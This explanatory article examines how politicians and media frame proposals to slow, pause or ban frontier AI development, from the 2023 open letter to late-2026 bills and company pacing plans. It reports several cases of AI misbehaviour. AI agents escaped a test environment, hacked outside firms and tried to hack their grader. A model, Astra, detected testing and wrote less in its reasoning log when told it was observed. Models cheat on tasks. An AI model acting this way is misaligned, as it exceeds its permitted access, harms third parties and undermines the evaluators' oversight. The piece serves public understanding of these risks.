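# Political and media framing of proposals to slow or pause AI development

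## What has been proposed, and what does it mean to frame it?

Proposals to slow or pause AI development call for limiting how fast companies build more capable artificial intelligence, or for stopping some part of that work. They reached a wide public in March 2023, when more than a thousand business leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. By the end of 2026, the people making them included members of the US Congress, over a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, and the chief executives of two of those companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

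People who propose slowing or pausing AI development want different things. Some want training to stop, some want it to go more slowly, and others object to a particular kind of future system or to data centers. Politicians and journalists often call all of these positions a "pause" or "slowdown", and their descriptions usually imply a view about what is wrong and who is to blame.

### The basic terms

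A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models keep changing, any proposal to restrict them has to define which ones it covers. The signatories of 2023 used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, based theirs on computing power in the bill they introduced in September 2026. The House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and a new federal secretary would adjust the figure every year.

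Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, but the exact definition varies. On 3 September 2026, Sanders announced his plan to ban it, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, the definition no longer included "match". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version that requires a system to exceed people across most domains, or to have the means to destroy or disempower humanity. The change matters because the earlier wording could arguably have covered a product already on the market. On the day of Sanders's announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman,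 said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI as able as a person in all areas.

President Trump has since made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that US documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He also promised in the speech to encourage superintelligence, by which he seems to have meant AI in general.

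Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. On 30 November he wrote that models cannot yet build their successors on their own, though they may manage it in the near future, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The two statements are compatible because the term is loose enough to cover AI helping people with the work, which is what he described in September, as well as AI doing it alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November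 that such help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

### What a frame is

Communicators frame an issue by selecting some aspects of it and making them salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. This definition comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which tried to give a single meaning to a word that several disciplines were using casually. *Framing* uses the example of the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated a civil war abroad as the problem and communist rebels as its source, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and commended US support for the other side. A single sentence can contain several of these parts, and a frame may lack one or two of them.

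For Entman, what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. He argues that before the 1991 war with Iraq, American news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. It rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait because no leading politician was arguing for it, and as a result few people came to support it.

Entman also cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other was a gamble, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, 22 percent chose it. Disputes over AI seldom isolate the effect of wording in this way, because rival descriptions also bring in different facts. Entman cautions that a frame in a text is not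 guaranteed to influence readers, because they bring their own beliefs to it.

Framing affects what people take an issue to be, while agenda setting affects how important they think it is through the amount of attention it gets. A newspaper that puts AI safety on its front page every day for a week raises the subject on the public agenda, whatever the articles say. One short item that calls Amodei's essay a marketing ploy ahead of a share sale frames the essay as self-interested but does little to raise the subject on the agenda.

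The sentence "AI companies call for a slowdown" does little framing by Entman's test. It names a remedy and who wants it, but leaves readers to supply the problem, the cause and the judgement. Three frames common in the debate supply them in different ways.

| Frame | The sentence rewritten | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | "AI companies ask America to ease off while China catches up" | The US loses its lead | Companies and officials who would hold back US developers | Slowing down is weak | Build at full speed |
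| Loss of control | "AI companies admit they may lose control of their systems and ask for time" | People cannot direct or stop the systems | Fast progress, above all AI building AI | Carrying on at this speed is reckless | Slow or stop until safeguards catch up |
| Regulatory capture | "AI leaders ask Washington for rules their rivals cannot afford" | A few companies control the market | Leading companies in search of protection | The safety talk is self-serving | Reject the rules |

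People in the debate have used all three framings. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump responded to Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". In an Associated Press interview included in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders asked whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made the capture argument in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases him as objecting that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams let the incumbents write those rules and keep newcomers out.

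A single argument can also combine frames. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the September essay an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This complaint is about both the race and regulatory capture. Amodei argues mainly from loss of control, but his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

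All three rewritten sentences leave out what is supposed to slow down, on whose order, and until when.

### Six kinds of proposal

Public debate tends to merge proposals that differ in those details. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), for example, opens its account of the September bill with industry and government "calls for a pause", eleven days after Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

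**A fixed-term pause** stops a defined activity for a set time. The 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is the standard case. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to voluntarily stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable way. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause would end after the set period, although "at least" left room for an extension. Sanders later quoted the letter's demands in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed the letter partly to alert the public.

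**A conditional halt** depends on events rather than dates. Alaga and Schuett propose one for AI developers in *Coordinated Pausing*. Under their plan, each model is tested for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. Work resumes when adequate safety measures are in place.

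Companies have made looser promises of this type. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes pledges by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if their technology advanced faster than their ability to operate it safely, and a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment if its guardrails fell behind. Under such pledges, the company decides whether the condition holds and when it has passed. Amodei's November proposal would give that decision to the government. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, he wants the government to have authority to halt any model too powerful to contain easily.

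The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill also belongs here, although no failed test would trigger it. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. As The Standard describes it, the bill gives no end date, so the length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department.

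**Pacing** means slowing the growth of AI capabilities while development continues. Amodei's September essay defines it as making sure that companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their developers and users intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* makes a weaker request. Its signatories, initially 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing, so that the option exists later. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

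Pacing would slow AI development without stopping it, so its effect depends on the numbers and thresholds chosen. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and each new frontier model would start another. On the day Amodei's proposal appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which instead proposes capability thresholds that a developer may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the main difference is that the law would decide under Amodei's proposal, and an agreement among laboratories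 would decide under OpenAI's. The OpenAI essay doesn't name anyone to check compliance or any penalty for ignoring the limits.

People who want AI development to stop do not regard pacing as a milder version of stopping. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading the November essay, Häggström revised the slower speed from 50 to 85. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not say whether he would also oppose a pause that all relevant parties joined. The complaint is fair, because a halt by one company is a different proposal from a halt by every company in the world, even if both stop the same activity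 for the same length of time.

**A ban on superintelligence** would prohibit a type of system, however quickly or slowly it was developed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. Sanders and Casar's bill would impose a permanent ban. The new department would enforce it, and individuals who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill combines this ban with a temporary pause on another kind of AI, and a person could support either without the other.

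**A data centre moratorium** stops construction without restricting the AI models themselves. The bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, which include sites running AI models at scale and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Existing sites could keep operating, so companies could still train models on the computers they had. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on federal review of AI products before release, on sharing the economic gains with workers, and on the effects of data centres on electricity bills, the climate and nearby communities, and one of those laws had expressly ended it. These conditions can attract people who worry about their electricity bills but have no opinion on superintelligence.

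**A company's delay of its own model** binds nobody else. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei cited security and alignment as the reasons, said no incident had prompted the move, and said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period he wants in law. Separately, it has paused the general release of new frontier models, so "Anthropic delays its model" can refer to either the pretraining delay or the release pause. The Freedom Bunker headline described the delay as a halt.

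OpenAI has also paused its own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the company was forced to pause model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked into outside firms. He and Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September.

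A company's delay is hard to trust because outsiders cannot check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It also gives some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

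### The main proposals by date

| Date | Who | Proposal or decision | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Over 1,000 signatories of an open letter | Stop training systems above GPT-4 for at least six months | Fixed-term pause |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay deployment if guardrails fall behind | Conditional halt |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | Ban |
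| 25 March 2026 | Sanders | Stop building AI data centres until Congress passes AI laws (S. 4214) | Data centre moratorium |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic | Slow down if every rival does the same, as Tech Trenches describes the pledge | Pacing |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Pause its own training after the breach by its agents | Company's delay |
| 28 July 2026 | 1,134 AI company employees | Develop the tools to pace AI later | Pacing |
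| 3 September 2026 | Sanders | Announcement of a superintelligence ban and a pause on advanced AI | Ban and conditional halt |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among democracies, then global coordination | Pacing |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Ban and conditional halt |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Pause training and evaluation of its most capable models | Company's delay |
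| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Five principles for a federal law, including a wait of 60 to 90 days | Pacing and conditional halt |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Delay pretraining by at least six weeks; wait 14 days before using new models for capability research | Company's delay and pacing |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Shared capability thresholds, with safeguards required at each | Pacing |

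## How were the pause calls of 2023 and 2025 received?

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and came out about a week later, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium as the fallback, while other AI research continued. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Policymakers would meanwhile work on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

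The letter's organisers put their case as four questions: should people let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation? The first two questions extend problems that people already had in 2023. Most of the dispute over the letter was about the last two, which concern systems that nobody had built.

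Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 open letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. By August 2026 the institute's page showed 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were forged, including those of Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute blamed people who had found the letter on social media before its official release.

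### "Elon Musk's AI letter"

Headlines presented the letter as Musk's, although he had no part in drafting it. The Star ran an Agence France-Presse report under the headline *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics*. Two days after the letter was published, Reuters ran the headline *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The web address of the report by Fortune (2023) names Musk and Wozniak and calls the pause a "6 month ban". The organisers also used famous names. In its newsletter that week, the Future of Life Institute invited readers to join Bengio, Wozniak and Harari.

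Musk's signature also raised suspicions about his motives. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms in 2018, and PC Gamer reported that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that a limit at GPT-4 would mainly stop OpenAI and give other companies time to catch up, including some that employed signatories. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told Reuters that he found the idea "quite hilarious" and that the letter was not about one company. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, later that year, so the suspicion about him was reasonable. But it doesn't explain why hundreds of academics signed, and a pause could be a good idea even if one of its backers stood to gain.

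Reporters who looked beyond Musk found disagreement among people worried about AI. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* described two camps of critics. One, which Axios called "longtermist", feared that a future AI might acquire both the goal and the power to destroy humanity. The other thought that the letter exaggerated the power of language models and drew attention away from biased recommendations and misinformation. People in the industry who objected to any slowdown opposed both camps.

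Critics framed AI development as a race with China from the first day. Daniel Castro of the industry-funded Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told Axios that a pause would let China gain an advantage. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control. The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, because the letter asked for "at least" six months and the organisers admitted that the governance work would take longer.

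Others questioned whether a pause was feasible. The computer scientist Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, which he thought would be anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science director, responded to talk of pulling the plug by saying she was not sure there was a single plug. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, complained that the moratorium contained no literal proposals. The letter did contain a paragraph of proposals, but few people were discussing that paragraph.

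### The charge of hype

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, as evidence that AI can pose profound risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded within days. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holds them accountable for what their products do.

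They also said the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, which they listed as the exploitation of workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. This is partly unfair. The letter raises concerns about propaganda and "unelected tech leaders", and it proposes watermarks, but it doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data.

Reuters also reported two narrower complaints. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The organisers suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation in its training run, which legislators later adopted as a threshold. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cited, had argued that existing AI could already worsen existential risks such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions. On her account, AI can be dangerous without reaching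 human-level intelligence, so a pause on larger models would leave much of the danger in place.

Tegmark answered that citing someone meant only that the person supported the sentence in question, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The institute listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour among the harms that concerned it and called the two sets of concerns "not mutually exclusive". One person can hold both, but the critics were also complaining about attention, which is limited. Reporters and legislators who spend a week on extinction have less time for wage theft, even if they care about both.

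News outlets emphasized the researchers' accusation over their proposed remedy. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* included the word "Fearmongering" in its headline. Someone who read only the headline could have mistaken the four researchers for defenders of the industry, but they wanted stricter control of AI companies than the companies themselves did.

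### Why people signed

Many signatories were closer to these critics than the coverage suggested. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". All the participants thought AI development was moving too fast.

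The early signatories who took part in the study signed to influence other people. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down without looking weak, and others wanted regulators to act or the public to pay attention. They worried about, among other things, manipulation, job losses, dependence on chatbots and the power of a few companies. The study was a student project without peer review, and three quarters of the people contacted did not take part, so its proportions may not hold for all early signatories, let alone for the tens of thousands who added their names later. It still shows that a signature is poor evidence of what someone believes. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working on more powerful models.

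### Six months later

By September 2023 no laboratory had paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the debate had deepened public unease and made it normal to voice strong fears about AI. Polls showed that voters were worried, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI.

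Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had by then begun to talk about "slowing down" rather than a six-month pause. He called the voluntary commitments inadequate. He answered the China argument by pointing out that Beijing already required approval for chatbots before release, which to him proved that governments can slow AI if they want to. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged its own cause. He called it "virtue signaling" that implied only its writers cared about humanity, and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

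Axios was right about the pause and about the growth in concern, but it is much less certain that the letter caused that growth. ChatGPT was released only four months before the letter, and people may have become uneasy from using it or seeing what it could do to their jobs.

### From extinction to superintelligence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in California, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Sam Altman signed it. The statement did not propose a pause or any other policy. In Entman's terms, it named a problem but not its cause or remedy, which made it easy for people who agreed on little else to sign.

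The New York Times covered the statement under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". Critics, who in March had suspected an attempt to sabotage a competitor, now suspected advertising because some of those leaders were selling the technology. Bender called the statement a media stunt that made the companies' products look more powerful than they were.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public strongly supports it. The public could therefore keep the prohibition in place even after scientists were satisfied. The statement does not explain how to measure public support or who would decide that scientists agree.

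The organisers had also gathered a different kind of coalition. The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026, the date now given on the institute's website), names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Signatures from such varied people countered the old objection that only a small circle of technologists and their donors worried about the dangers of AI. They also meant that each news outlet could choose which names to put first.

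| Outlet | Names at the start of the report | Word for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Prince Harry, Meghan, Bannon, Hinton | Ban |
| PR Daily | Wozniak, Bannon | Global pause |
| Turning Point USA | Wozniak, Branson, then Bengio and Hinton | Global halt |

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put a royal and a scientist in the headline. Turning Point USA, a conservative activist group, began its list of signatories with Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson, although Steve Bannon, a prominent figure of the American right, had also signed. PR Daily's *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond*, written for public relations staff, treated the breadth of the coalition as a reputational problem and advised companies to speak up about safety or risk looking evasive. None of these choices is inaccurate,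 but a list of names shows who is worried without explaining why, and when Harry and Bannon appear in the first line, most of the story is about how surprising it is to see them together.

The terms used for the proposal vary more than they should. "Pause" suggests that existing work would stop and later resume, but the signatories wanted to forbid something that did not yet exist. "Ban" is closer but leaves out the conditions, which Zvi Mowshowitz conveyed with "For Now" in the title of his commentary, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The organisers' side was also inconsistent. In the press release, Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while Tegmark says experts want to ban superintelligence.

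Tegmark also says there that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll, released the same day, found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, and his figure appears to include everyone else. In the poll result closest to the statement, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. That is still a clear majority, though the campaigners published the poll to support their case.

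### The technopanic argument

Some opponents of these campaigns argue that the alarm itself does harm. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) makes this argument most fully. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher who studies technology journalism, Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Taylor Barkley was director of public policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technology. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly.

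They argue that news outlets give extinction more room than other AI risks because frightening stories attract readers. A Guardian editor reported that worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times the audience of best-case ones. In their account, campaigners supply quotations out of conviction, and companies do so because fear advertises a powerful product. Politicians then feel pressure to act and target whichever harm looks most prominent. The result, they fear, will be licensing, caps on computing power or state control of research, with the loss of useful inventions and civil liberties. They argue that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power in the same way and held back cheap energy for decades.

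Britain is a good example for them. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times that governments should confine work on "God-like AI" to a secure facility, and by June he was leading the government's AI taskforce. Most of their other evidence is weaker. They cite over 90 AI bills introduced by American legislators by the summer of 2023 and nearly 700 by April 2024, but the two counts come from different trackers and include bills on every AI subject. The State Department commissioned its report comparing advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction in November 2022, before either open letter. They concede that most governments had not acted on the extreme proposals. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy, the kind of present harm they want policymakers to address.

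Their polling evidence has a timing problem. The survey they call perhaps the most insightful, by Monmouth University, found that the share of Americans worried about AI as a threat to human existence rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 56 percent in 2023. But Monmouth published it on 15 February 2023, a day before the New York Times column about an unsettling chatbot that they describe as a turning point in coverage, and before the pause letter came out in March.

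To establish the argument, researchers would need to measure how alarmist a defined sample of news was, then show that lawmakers who saw more alarmist coverage proposed stricter rules than comparable lawmakers who saw less. They would also have to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the events behind it, since a new product or an accident can influence reporters and lawmakers at the same time. Finally, they would need to show that the rules were extreme for the size of the risk, which they cannot do by studying the press because it depends on how dangerous AI is.

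Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues agree with DAIR that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, but they want policy that favours innovation, while DAIR wants stricter regulation of companies. Supporting the claim requires evidence that attention to present harms fell, or grew less than it otherwise would have. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found the opposite tendency in Sweden, where near-term risks became more prominent from 2022. They classified 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI, published between 2000 and October 2023, by whether the core argument concerned concrete, near-term risks or hypothetical and existential ones. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians 14, so in Sweden at least, politicians were not leading the debate. The sample is small and covers only opinion pages, and it cannot show what would have happened without the pause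 letter.

The growth of AI news also makes crowding out harder to test. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that coverage expanded so much after November 2022 that almost any AI topic would have taken up more space than before. The number of stories about bias could therefore have risen even as their share of AI coverage fell. Researchers have since used a survey experiment to test the effect on readers directly. Among lawmakers, crowding out would mean that hearings or bills on extinction displaced ones on present harms, and neither DAIR nor Weiss-Blatt and colleagues identify any such case.

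## How do AI experts themselves argue for and against slowing down?

Much of the argument in 2023 was about systems that nobody had built. By the autumn of 2026, supporters of a slowdown could point to things AI systems had already done, and those supporters included the heads of the companies that built the systems. They argue that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to test and control them, and that the gap is likely to widen because AI now does part of the research that produces new AI. They also argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so companies and governments need to slow down together, and each needs a way to check on the others.

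### Less reliable tests

In his September essay, Amodei says he changed his mind because of the faster pace of AI research and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence of how such agents can behave, but the timing and the damage estimate are his forecast.

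Companies rely on tests to catch this behaviour before release, and the tests are getting harder to trust. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez gives the example of OpenAI's Astra. Astra detected that it was being tested around half the time, so its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, a written log of its reasoning, but Astra wrote much less there when they told it that someone was reading. Rodriguez says OpenAI released the model even though its testers had said they could not judge its safety.

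Anthropic's risk assessment is less alarming than the essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In August the company rated the risk of its models going off the rails as "low", up from "very low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The two are compatible if the danger lies mainly in later models, as Amodei argues.

Slowing down only helps if researchers have something useful to do with the time. Amodei thinks they had little useful work to do in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian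 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for, including better testing, more careful operations and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model).

This answers only part of the case made in the 2023 pause letter. Its signatories also wanted time to write safety protocols and set up regulators, and neither task required a model capable of deception.

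### AI that helps to build AI

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea that AI could speed up its own development to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". If AI sped up everything equally, safety research would keep pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that AI will speed up capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies, or society's ability to understand and respond.

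*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, is the most prominent recent statement of this concern. Its 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Qubit, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói*, 2026), so their employers have not endorsed the paper.

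Part of their evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 1 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. According to the summary published by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. Those systems could then build better successors, which would increase the effective workforce again.

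The loop could still stall if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce. Economists measure this with the returns to research, or *r*, which is roughly how many times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Dong (董静), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the paper uses central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, drawn from the history of three areas of AI research.

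Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. In the simplest model, AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, and the amount of research done each day grows in proportion to AI's efficiency. If *r* is exactly 1, the total research effort keeps doubling at a steady rate. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 87 percent as long as the one before, and if *r* is 1.9, about 54 percent. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

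Chan and colleagues calculate that if companies fully automate AI research and the returns stay in this range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation depends on those conditions, and the researchers do not claim that an explosion has begun. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) lists the obstacles they acknowledge. Models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes at least three months. If training still took that long, a year's progress in five weeks would have to come mostly from changes that don't require a new large model. The historical estimates of *r* may also be too high, because they come from a period when companies were adding both computing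 power and researchers.

Earlier estimates of the speed-up varied widely. In September 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cited research based on interviews with AI researchers that put it at 2 to 20 times. Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought, who later contributed to Chan and colleagues' paper, thought capabilities might increase a thousandfold in a year. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help is at the bottom of the 2-to-20 range. This outside measurement is more useful than a company's account of itself, but it doesn't show whether the rate will keep rising.

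Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring new medicines forward by years or decades. They also fear that it could happen faster than society can adapt, leave people with little oversight of the research, and turn one company's or country's modest lead into a decisive one. They recommend that governments prepare emergency plans, place auditors inside AI companies, and require those companies to report how much of their research AI does. They also want governments to develop ways to constrain an explosion, including a speed limit on capabilities and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. They warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

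### Why a company cannot slow down alone for long

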